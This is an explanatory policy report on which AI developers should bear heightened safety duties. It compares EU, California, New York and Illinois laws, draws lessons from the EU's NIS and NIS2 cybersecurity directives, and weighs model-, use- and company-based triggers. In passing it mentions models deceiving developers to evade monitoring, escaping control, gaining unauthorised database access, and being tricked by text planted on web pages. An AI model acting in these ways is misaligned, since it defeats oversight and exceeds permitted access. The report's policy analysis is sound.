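# Deciding Which AI Developers and Deployers Should Carry Heightened Safety Obligations

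## Why some AI organisations carry more duties than others

Laws on advanced AI place their heaviest duties on a small number of organisations. Legislatures usually start with a list of safety duties, such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents and guarding the model against theft. They must then state who owes these duties. The legal test for this is called the scope rule, and duties beyond those of ordinary AI firms are called heightened obligations.

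Lawmakers agree more on the duties than on who should owe them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026. Nearly all of them call for a published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks and steps to reduce those risks, but they differ widely on which companies and models these duties cover. California passed its law in 2025, yet *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still faces in putting it into practice.

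### Models, systems and the path to release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and turn an input into an output. An AI system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions and other software. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company and run inside a thousand other products. The laws discussed here concern general-purpose models. The EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. US state laws use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing.

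A developer is an organisation that trains a model or substantially modifies one. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank that uses an AI assistant. One company can be both. In the US state laws, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the developer deploys the model and a bank that only uses it does not.

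A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge body of data, then trains it further on narrower examples or by rewarding good outputs. Staff test the model and often start using it themselves, for instance to write the company's own software. This internal deployment can go on for some time before any release. The developer may release the model as a chat product, through paid access for other businesses, or as weights that anyone can download. Other companies then build systems on the model or retrain it for their own purposes, and the developer keeps updating it.

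Some dangers arise well before release. A thief can copy the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and a model with access to a developer's internal computers can do damage there. The European Commission's guidelines therefore start the clock early: according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a provider's duties run from the start of pre-training through every later phase, including changes made after release. California's statute takes a similar line by counting anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model as a frontier developer. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which the state laws define by the amount of computation used in training.)

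### Four laws and what they require

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

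California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to write detailed rules (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent law. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government access to their models before release.

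All four laws sort developers into tiers. In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but only a "large frontier developer", one that also has high revenue, must meet the full list of duties.

The state laws centre on the safety framework. The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten matters, including the capability levels at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at those levels, its use of outside assessors, and its handling of risks from internal use. The company sets its own danger levels and responses, but must comply with them once it publishes them. In New York, a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million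 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The reasoning behind this design is that companies hold most of the technical expertise and officials still have little evidence to write rules from. Under this approach, which Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify", the company designs its safeguards and discloses the evidence for them, and public bodies check its work. One weakness is that a company can comply by promising little. A purely voluntary approach also has a poor record. By 2025 the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, yet a review that year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

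Risk assessment means finding out what harm a particular model could cause, either through misuse or on its own. The EU AI Act requires evaluation with state-of-the-art methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under the state laws, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its assessments and their results when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few duties that apply to unreleased models.

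Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to a public authority within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. But a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's monitoring, even if nobody has come to harm, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

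Only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year and give that auditor access to their unredacted documents. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether the model is safe. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluators but dropped the requirement before their bills became final. New York's provision had met fierce opposition.

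Weights need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. State frameworks must therefore cover the security of unreleased weights, and the EU duty also covers the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

### The harms in view

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not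 count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

The EU counts a wider range of harms as systemic risk, including serious effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". It treats a model's reach, as well as its abilities, as a source of risk. A single death or a breach of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident.

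How many developers a law should cover depends partly on the danger it addresses. Few models could give expert help with a nerve agent, so a law aimed at that danger can reasonably cover few developers. Large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice includes among its risks, depends at least as much on how many people use a model as on how capable it is, so a less capable but very popular model may pose a greater risk. Some AI dangers are no longer speculative. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

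### Reasons to leave most firms out

Cost is the argument legislators hear most. Much of the expense is fixed and so burdens the smallest companies most, because drafting a framework or preparing for an audit takes a lot of work whatever the company's size. SB 53 opens with a finding that the state should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Critics doubt that a narrow scope achieves this. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, granted that the law makes some thoughtful allowance for startups but said that regulating how companies develop the technology "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest players. The complaint looks weak for most startups, because the statute places no duties on a firm that builds products on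 someone else's model and trains no frontier model of its own. It is stronger for a startup that wants to train frontier models or expects other states to copy the law with a lower threshold.

Regulators also have limited capacity. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Using these powers takes skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the year before its enforcement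 powers began, the office held technical discussions with individual providers about how they assess risk, the European Commission says. Officials can do that with a dozen companies but could hardly do it with a thousand. Fees solve part of the problem, and New York will charge the large frontier developers for the cost of its new office. But it takes time to find people who can judge a model evaluation, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

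The strongest reason is that the gravest risks currently come from a few firms. CSIS observes that only a handful have the computing resources, expertise and capital to keep advancing model capabilities. Its study cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above the compute threshold in the state laws and around fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold. Those counts are probably too low, since they rest on outside estimates and the three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from 2025. Even if the true counts were several times higher, the models would still belong to a short list of companies.

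The newest capabilities stay concentrated among the leading developers, but each one spreads as other developers learn to get the same performance from smaller and cheaper models. A legislature that covers only the leaders is betting that a danger will appear in their models first, early enough for others to prepare before less closely watched developers reach the same capability.

### Two ways to get the scope wrong

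A scope rule can cover the harmless, and it can miss the dangerous.

If a law covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a meteorological institute would need a catastrophic-risk framework for a large model that can only forecast the weather. The Commission's guidelines address this by excluding models that exceed the computation threshold for general-purpose models but do only a specialised job, such as weather forecasting, transcription or image upscaling. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research on AI.

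Suppose a company of twenty people trains a modest model on virology data, and the model turns out to give expert-level advice on making a pathogen more transmissible. The company has little revenue and used little computation, so SB 53 would not require it to produce a framework or a risk assessment, or to report an incident even after an accident. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this kind of case as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. When the legislature passed SB 53, it promised to spare smaller companies, but it also found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

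Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, such as weather-forecasting models, and raising it does the reverse. A legislature can reduce both errors at once only by finding a criterion that tracks danger more closely. That is hard because nobody can observe a model's danger directly before the model exists, so legislators use proxies such as computation or revenue. SB 53 lists the qualities that make a proxy usable: a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Those qualities favour crude measures. Testing what a model can do would track danger more closely, but a developer can run the test only once the model exists.

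Imposing duties on a harmless company is easier to notice than missing a dangerous one. The harmless company complains, and its costs are fairly easy to estimate. When the law fails to cover a dangerous developer, the mistake may go unnoticed until harm occurs. Most of these duties exist to give the government information, so officials also lose the reports that could have revealed the mistake. This is a reason to draw the line somewhat too wide. But a wide line also spreads a small staff over many harmless companies and leaves less time for the dangerous ones, so it can cause regulators to miss them.

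Both errors become more common when several authorities decide separately which organisations to cover. Under the 2016 cybersecurity directive, for example, each EU country chose its own operators of essential services, and the results were very uneven.

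## What happened when EU countries each chose their own essential operators

The EU's 2016 law on the security of "network and information systems", usually called the NIS Directive, required organisations such as power companies, hospitals and water utilities to take security measures in proportion to their risks and report serious incidents to a national authority. A directive binds governments, so companies owe nothing until their country writes it into national law. This one also left each country to decide which of its organisations the duties would cover. The European Commission's *Assessing the consistency of the approaches taken by Member States* (2019) compared the results country by country. AI law does not yet have a similar record of many authorities applying one loosely worded scope rule.

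### From a list of sectors to a list of companies

The directive's annex named seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Each country went through these and drew up a list of the services it considered essential, such as distributing electricity or running a railway. Its authorities then applied three tests to each organisation that provided one of those services:

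- The service had to be essential to critical social or economic activity, which in practice meant that it was on the national list.
- The service had to depend on network and information systems.
- An incident would need to have "significant disruptive effects" on the service.

Authorities used nearly all their judgement on the question of disruption. Many assumed that every organisation depends on its computers. The directive listed factors for assessing disruption, including the number of users, the organisation's market share and, for a bank, its yearly number of transactions, but it gave no figures, so most countries set their own thresholds. When an organisation provided its service in several countries, the authorities had to consult one another before deciding.

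The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that computers use to turn a web address into the numerical address of a machine. It was one of the listed kinds of digital infrastructure, and a company that runs part of it plainly depends on its computers. In Germany, such a company became an operator of essential services if it managed at least 250,000 domains. If it also served customers in Poland, the German authority was supposed to consult the Polish one first.

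Most countries gave much of the work of identifying operators to the ministries or agencies that already oversaw each sector, because those bodies knew the industry best. Others kept it in a single office, partly because companies were more willing to share information with an authority that had no other power over them. Officials usually picked the operators, often using questionnaires that the companies filled in. In some countries, companies had to work out whether they qualified and then come forward. The Commission thought both methods should produce much the same list if the criteria were explicit and the fines for failing to come forward were high enough.

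The Commission cared about consistency partly because attacks cross borders. In May 2017 the WannaCry program, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, reached more than 150 countries in a day and infected an estimated 200,000 computers. If one country overlooked an important operator, an attack there could spread to its neighbours. Consistency also mattered to companies, because a firm on one country's list paid for security measures that a similar firm across the border could skip.

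### What the 2019 review found

Commission officials gathered their data between November 2018 and September 2019. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), they used a standard form prepared by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, along with meetings of national officials and interviews with authorities in nine countries. By the legal deadline in November 2018, only 15 of the 28 member states (which then included the UK) had sent substantial information. In July 2019 the Commission sent formal warning letters to six member states. When it published the review that October, five countries had still sent only part of their data, and three of those (Austria, Belgium and Slovenia) had reported no operators.

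The national lists averaged 35 essential services, ranging from 12 in Hungary and the Netherlands to 87 in Poland. These figures are a poor measure of how much each country covered, because countries described their services at different levels of detail. In electricity, Estonia listed only "electricity supply", which could cover as many companies as the six services Bulgaria listed.

The contents of the lists are better evidence. Portugal listed the companies that transmit and distribute electricity but not those that generate it, whereas Denmark and Bulgaria listed all three. In rail, France listed seven services, including train maintenance, and Finland listed two. Italy, the Netherlands, Hungary and Cyprus listed none. A train maintenance firm could therefore have duties under the directive in France but none in Italy. The Commission could not always tell what a country's list covered,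 and the directive gave it no way to find out. For example, Poland's "passenger railway transport" may or may not have included traffic control.

Thresholds varied just as much. Germany's threshold for DNS companies was 250,000 domains and Poland's was 100,000, so a company with 150,000 domains was an essential operator in Poland but not in Germany. Sweden set its threshold at 25,000, Malta at 7,800 and Slovakia at just over 1,000. National size explains some of this variation, because a company with 8,000 domains may matter a great deal in Malta. But Denmark, with fewer than 6 million people, chose the same threshold as Poland, which has 38 million.

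Countries also set thresholds in different units. For internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other, Germany counted the connected networks, Denmark measured the volume of data and Malta used a market share of 25 percent. Lithuania applied one test to the whole digital sector, based on more than 145,000 inhabitants. One country combined seven factors in a single formula, and France had no official thresholds for digital infrastructure. The European Commission noted that even identical thresholds could have produced different results, because some countries used a threshold only as a preliminary filter or as one consideration among several.

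The number of operators ranged from 20 in Cyprus to 10,897 in Finland, with an average of 633. The average is not very informative because Finland's method included a very large number of health sector organisations. Without Finland, the average for the remaining 24 countries falls to about 205. The median country, France, had 127. The table compares some of the Commission's figures with each country's population in 2019.

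| Country | Essential services listed | Operators chosen | Population (millions) | Operators per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 20 | 10,897 | 5.5 | 198 |
| Portugal | 26 | 1,250 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Slovakia | 28 | 273 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Sweden | 27 | 326 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Italy | 37 | 553 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 15 | 573 | 83 | 0.7 |
| Czechia | 31 | 50 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Poland | 87 | 142 | 38 | 0.4 |
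| France | 70 | 127 | 67 | 0.2 |

Finland chose nearly 290 times as many operators per head as Germany. Hospitals and clinics explain that ratio, but the gaps lower down the table are harder to explain. Per head, Portugal chose roughly sixty times as many operators as France, and Slovakia chose about ten times as many as Czechia, although those two were one country until 1993. Listing many services did not necessarily lead a country to choose many companies, as Poland and Germany show.

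The Commission could not establish which countries had chosen badly, because governments did not have to report the names of their operators. Without the names, it could not check whether countries had treated two companies of the same size in the same sector differently. Some of the variation reflected real differences between economies, since a country with one national water company needs fewer entries than a country with hundreds of local ones. Some came from a disagreement about the law. A few countries chose no banks because they believed other EU rules already imposed equivalent duties on banks, but most countries disagreed.

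The review also does not show that countries with short lists suffered more from attacks. The European Commission conceded in 2020 that there was no comparable EU-wide data on what security spending achieves. There is strong evidence that coverage was uneven, but the claim that this caused harm rests on argument.

Eleven countries also went beyond the seven sectors. The most common additions were data centres, insurers and online government services. Others included postal services, national exam authorities and, in one country, collective catering.

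Consultation between countries mostly did not happen. Only two countries contacted others comprehensively about shared operators, and a few more did so now and then. The Commission found several reasons:

- Countries that finished early had nobody to consult, because their neighbours had not yet chosen.
- Some governments treated the names of operators as classified and had no secure channel for sending them.
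- A company active across Europe required conversations with a large number of authorities.
- Officials disagreed about the purpose, which some took to be notifying each other and others took to be aligning their thresholds.
- A country that heard from two neighbours about the same company could not always match the rules of both.

### How NIS2 replaced judgement with a size rule

The Commission found "a considerable degree of fragmentation" and attributed it partly to the directive's design. Between spring 2019 and July 2020, its officials visited all 27 remaining member states, some by video, and interviewed 117 authorities and 136 operators. The directive's replacement, NIS2, became law in December 2022, and countries had until October 17, 2024 to write it into national law.

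NIS2 takes most of this choice away from national authorities. Its two annexes list sectors and kinds of organisation, and an organisation of a listed kind is covered if it is at least medium-sized by the EU's standard definition. In general that means 50 or more employees, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Nobody has to judge how disruptive a failure would be, so a company can tell from its headcount and accounts whether it is covered, and the answer should be the same in every member state. The rule covers many more organisations as a result, since a 60-person firm of a listed kind is included even if its failure would cause little disruption.

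Large covered companies in the more critical sectors are "essential entities". Medium-sized companies in those sectors, and medium-sized or large ones in the other listed sectors, are mostly "important entities". Both classes have largely the same security duties. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* explains that authorities audit and check essential entities regularly, but generally look into important entities only after an incident or evidence of a breach. Essential entities also face higher maximum fines.

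A size rule alone would miss small organisations that matter, a problem already noted in the 2019 review. A clinic may serve few people, yet patients could die if its systems failed, and a supply chain can depend on a small logistics firm. NIS2 therefore covers some organisations whatever their size. Some are covered because of their type, such as DNS companies and the registries that run top-level domains like ".fr". Others are covered because of their role, for instance as the only provider of an essential service in a country, or because their failure could threaten public safety or create a systemic risk. NIS2 also covers organisations that a government has identified as critical under a companion directive on physical resilience. In Luxembourg, such a decision brings in the whole organisation regardless of headcount or turnover, according to Agefi Luxembourg (2026).

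The exceptions based on role bring back some of the discretion that the size rule removed, because each country must decide whose failure would be serious enough to qualify. But countries now use that discretion to add a limited number of small organisations to a common list, whereas before they chose the whole list themselves.

NIS2 also changed how authorities find out who is covered. Organisations must give their national authority their name, sector, contact details and the countries where they provide services. Each country had to compile its first list by April 2025. In the digital sector, national authorities also pass details to ENISA, which keeps a common registry.

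The directive also puts many digital companies under the supervision of a single country, including providers of cloud computing, data centres, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks. That country is the one where the company has its main establishment, normally where management makes cybersecurity decisions. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the countries where it offers services, and that country supervises it. This makes much of the old consultation procedure unnecessary for these digital companies. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Targeted Amendments to NIS2 to Simplify Compliance* notes that other companies still deal with each national authority, so an energy group with subsidiaries in six countries deals with six.

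### What stayed uneven after the repair

Most governments were late in writing the NIS2 Directive into national law. In November 2024 the European Commission began infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states (*Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). Wavestone's *NIS 2* (2026) reports that 20 countries had finished by January 1, 2026. Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026) lists five that still had no such law in March: France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain.

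Luxembourg adopted its law in May. In July the Commission took the other four to the EU's Court of Justice and asked it to impose a lump sum and daily penalties (The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*). The Dutch law took effect on August 15, 2026 (Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026)). France's National Assembly passed its bill by 464 votes to 64 on November 17, 25 months after the deadline, but the Assembly and the Senate must still agree on a common text (LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026)). Transposition of the 2016 directive was faster, with all 28 countries reporting it complete within 16 months of the deadline.

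Passing a law does not produce a complete list either. The official Dutch register held 2,942 organisations on August 13, 2026, two days before the law took effect (Monterie, 2026, *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*). The law covers an estimated 8,000 to 10,000, so between 29 and 37 percent had registered. The count has probably risen since. Still, when companies must determine for themselves whether the law covers them, the authority does not know which ones are missing.

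The increase in the number of regulated organisations helps to explain the delay. The Netherlands had reported 42 operators in 2019. In France, LCP expects the number of organisations with heightened duties to rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. The national cybersecurity agency cannot know each of them as it knew the original 500, and a report by the French Sénat describes a change of paradigm for both the agency and the companies.

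Countries also differ in what they have added or left out. NIS2, like the 2016 directive, sets minimum rules that each country may exceed, an approach called minimum harmonisation. Countries may decide, for example, whether to include local government, and Dutch municipalities must register. The Sénat noted that the French bill set higher maximum fines than other member states had chosen.

Some differences come from vague wording. NIS2 sets no minimum output for electricity producers, so companies wondered whether a few solar panels could bring them under the law. *Cybersecurity*, from heise online, describes this question as particularly controversial. In the chemical sector, Germany left out firms that only trade in chemicals, although the directive's text includes distributors.

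Countries differed even on how to judge a company's size. The EU's standard definition adds together the staff and turnover of linked companies, so a subsidiary with 40 employees counts as large if it belongs to a large group. The preamble to NIS2 lets countries consider how independent a subsidiary is where this result would be disproportionate. Germany's law ignores the rest of the group if the subsidiary runs its IT independently. Italy's law instead extends coverage to a linked company of any size if, for instance, it manages the systems on which a covered company's services depend. The same small subsidiary could therefore be covered in one country but not in another, although both apply the same size rule.

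In January 2026, while several countries were still writing the original rules into law, the European Commission proposed changing them. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would generally reserve "essential" status for firms larger than small mid-caps, a new category of firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The present line is 250 employees, with €50 million in turnover or €43 million on the balance sheet. Morrison Foerster estimates that about 22,500 companies would benefit. Their security duties would stay the same, and the main benefit would be avoiding routine audits and the higher fines.

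Other parts of the proposal address the unevenness directly. The rules would cover electricity producers only above one megawatt of capacity and would no longer cover chemical traders in any country. DNS companies would fall under the ordinary size rule, which would exempt small ones. Where the Commission has set technical security requirements, countries could no longer add their own. ENISA's registry would expand to include all essential and important entities, giving EU officials the names that the 2019 review lacked.

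The proposal has moved slowly. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) shows that in late May national officials were only about to start reading the NIS2 amendments line by line. Once Parliament and the Council agree on a text, countries will have twelve months to apply it.

### The causes, and which would return with AI developers

The Commission blamed the unevenness of the first round on the directive's design and on national methods. National discretion, minimum harmonisation and lateness each contributed, and each would affect a law on AI developers differently.

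National discretion caused most of the problems. Countries all worked from the same seven sectors, but they listed different services within them, set different thresholds and ended up with very different numbers of operators. The clearest improvement under NIS2 is that countries have less discretion. Disputes now concern borderline cases, such as how to treat solar panels and subsidiaries, whereas under the 2016 directive countries disagreed about entire industries.

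If several jurisdictions each decided which AI developers were dangerous enough to regulate, they would very probably disagree, as the EU countries did, because "systemic risk", like "significant disruptive effects", cannot be applied without a number or a judgement. Finland and Germany were choosing among different hospitals and power companies, so their lists varied in length. But very few companies train frontier models, and the same ones sell everywhere, so the lists of AI developers could not differ in length nearly as much. Instead, a developer would be covered in one jurisdiction and exempt in another for the same model.

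National discretion is also harder to justify for AI developers. The best argument for it under the 2016 directive was that each country knew its own conditions, since a DNS company with 8,000 domains may be vital in Malta and trivial in Germany. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous in both countries. Under the AI Act, the EU has given up national discretion over providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office alone supervises.

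Minimum harmonisation, which lets countries go beyond the EU rules, had less effect on who was covered than its reputation suggests. By 2019 countries had chosen only 157 operators in the sectors they added, out of about 15,800 in total. Excluding Finland raises the share to only about 3 percent. Minimum harmonisation has more effect on what companies must do, for example when countries add technical requirements.

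Something similar is already happening in the United States, where no federal law sets minimum duties and each state writes its own. This is unlikely among EU countries for general-purpose models, because the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly without national laws to carry it out, and it sets one list of duties for providers of these models.

Requiring many legislatures to act causes delay. Under the 2016 directive, this left some organisations without duties for a time and made consultation impossible for the countries that were on time. The EU's rules on general-purpose models avoid both problems because they do not wait for national parliaments. Any scheme that relied on countries or states to pass matching laws would face the same delay. The delay would do more harm with AI because developers replace their leading models several times in 25 months, while a power grid changes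 little in that period.

This problem is partly offset for AI because people in France and Texas can also read a safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law, whereas protecting a Belgian hospital does little for a French one. Confidential incident reports do not benefit other jurisdictions in this way.

AI developers pose a new difficulty because they can choose where to put their offices. A water utility cannot leave the country that regulates it, so no government had to worry that a strict list would drive its operators abroad. The NIS2 rule for cloud companies shows the risk. The country where a cloud company has its main establishment supervises it, which spares the company from dealing with 27 regulators but also lets it pick its regulator by deciding where its managers sit. If countries differ in strictness or staffing, companies have a reason to choose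 the lenient ones. For AI developers, a single authority for the whole market, or a duty that applies wherever a company offers its model, avoids this better than a main-establishment rule.

The secrecy that hampered the 2019 review would mostly disappear with AI developers. Governments withheld operators' names because a list of critical infrastructure could help an attacker, but the leading AI developers are already publicly known. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a given model crosses the threshold, since developers do not always disclose how much computation they used and may run a model internally before anyone else hears of it. Officials in different jurisdictions could easily compare their lists but might still be unable to check them.

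Choosing AI companies by size would raise almost the same problem with small but critical organisations. A size rule is predictable and hard to dispute, but it misses the clinic, the sole supplier and the twenty-person company with a dangerous biology model. NIS2 keeps the size rule for most organisations and adds a power to include particular small ones. The EU AI Act similarly relies mainly on a computation threshold, but the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

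Deployers resemble the operators of 2016 much more closely than developers do. They are numerous and local, and their importance depends on their surroundings. For example, a hospital's AI system is more critical if there is no other hospital within 100 kilometres. If a law left each country to choose its critical deployers, the results could differ as much as those in the 2019 table. A uniform size rule would bring in many thousands of organisations, which no regulator has the staff to inspect.

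## Choosing what the duty attaches to: a model, a use or a company

Both versions of the EU's cybersecurity directive attach their duties to organisations. That suits a water utility, which runs one service in one place. It suits an AI developer less well, because a developer trains several models, sells them for use in thousands of other companies' products and uses some of them itself. A legislature can attach heightened obligations to the model, to a particular use of it or to the company that trains it, and officials will examine different things in each case.

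Suppose a developer trains a large model, makes a few smaller ones from it and sells access to a hospital, which uses the large model to decide which patients to see first. If the law covers models, officials examine how much computation went into the large model, what it can do in tests and what safeguards the developer added before release. California's vetoed SB 1047 took this approach.

If the law covers uses, officials ask a hospital that sorts patients with AI how the sorting works and who catches the mistakes. The same model would not be covered when it is used to write birthday poems. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, took this approach. It would have required companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans or insurance to write a risk plan and an impact assessment.

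If the law covers companies, officials look at the developer itself: who can copy the weights, how it vets new staff, who can stop a training run, and what it does with all its models, including small ones.

A law's trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, can differ from the subject of its duties. For example, a statute can cover companies based on the models they train and then regulate how those companies vet their staff. Keeping the two choices separate helps, because a good argument about the duties may have little bearing on the trigger.

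### The case for covering companies

The fullest argument for attaching the duty to companies is Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that a characteristic of the developer should trigger the duties, and that most of the duties should concern the developer's activities as a whole.

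They reject use-based rules for frontier risks because some of the dangers arise during training. A user cannot see that a model has learned to deceive, and can do little about it. A duty on the user also makes little sense if the model might defraud that user. Rules on uses also apply to far more organisations, which makes them costly for deployers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, instead treats rules for frontier developers as a complement to rules on uses.

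One objection to model-based rules is that training compute, their usual trigger, has become a weaker guide to ability, because a small model given more time to reason can now beat a larger one. A more distinctive objection is that some risks are not tied to any particular model.

One example is an algorithmic secret, a training method or design that a developer has found and its rivals have not. A foreign government that steals it can build a powerful model without the developer's weights, so a rule about guarding weights would not help. Legislators could hardly list the secrets to guard, since they cannot describe them in advance and the list might reveal them. Sabotage is similar. A developer that vets new hires badly may hire someone who wrecks its internal safety systems, and no test of a model would reveal this.

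Models that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model acts very capably on its own but lacks non-public data on creating biological threats, while a weaker model in the same company has that data. Each might pass if tested separately. They also doubt that a hundred small models working in parallel are safer than one big one just because each took less computation to train. Both examples are hypothetical, but the second is close to practice. By mid-2025, one leading developer had confirmed that some of its main products relied heavily on several models working in parallel.

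The paper then compares two American traditions of regulation. Drug regulators approve products one at a time. Drugs take years to develop, the process changes little from year to year, and what a manufacturer does after selling a pill does not usually make that pill more dangerous. Bank supervisors watch the whole institution, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI model resembles the bank's product. Its developer keeps running it, and attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards or planting text on web pages to trick it, so its safety depends on what the developer does from day to day.

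The comparison fits models that the developer runs on its own computers, but it fits less well once the developer has published the weights. Anyone can then run the model, and the developer's procedures no longer offer protection. A published model is more like a drug that has left the factory, so a check before release is more important.

A company rule also avoids the awkward question of when a model counts as new, which the law must answer if duties start with each new model. Developers often retrain, combine or add tools to existing models. A broad definition would require a full report after every small adjustment, and a narrow one could miss a large gain in ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at fixed intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its models. The developer might also have to disclose any decision likely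 to bring a large gain in capability, whatever the company calls it.

The list of frontier companies also changes more slowly than the list of frontier models, so a trigger such as a billion dollars of yearly spending on AI research should need fewer revisions than one based on the models' features.

### Small firms, large firms and the need for a named model

Three weeks before that paper appeared, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, came close to the opposite conclusion about triggers. It compared thresholds based on four things: the developer (its headcount, for example), the cost of training, what the model can do in tests, and the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it. It judged generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable".

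Their reason is that ordinary measures of company size are a poor guide to danger. A size test could miss a small firm that builds a highly influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by headcount. It could also cover an enormous company from another industry that was only trying AI out.

The objection about other industries has little force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because their sample trigger counts only spending on general-purpose AI. A supermarket chain with vast revenue and a small AI team would stay outside it. The objection about small firms is harder to answer, because the twenty-person company with a dangerous virology model would never come near a billion dollars of spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, company-based rules would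 still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. They suggest a separate company-based regime if there are few enough of these firms to manage, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure in any case.

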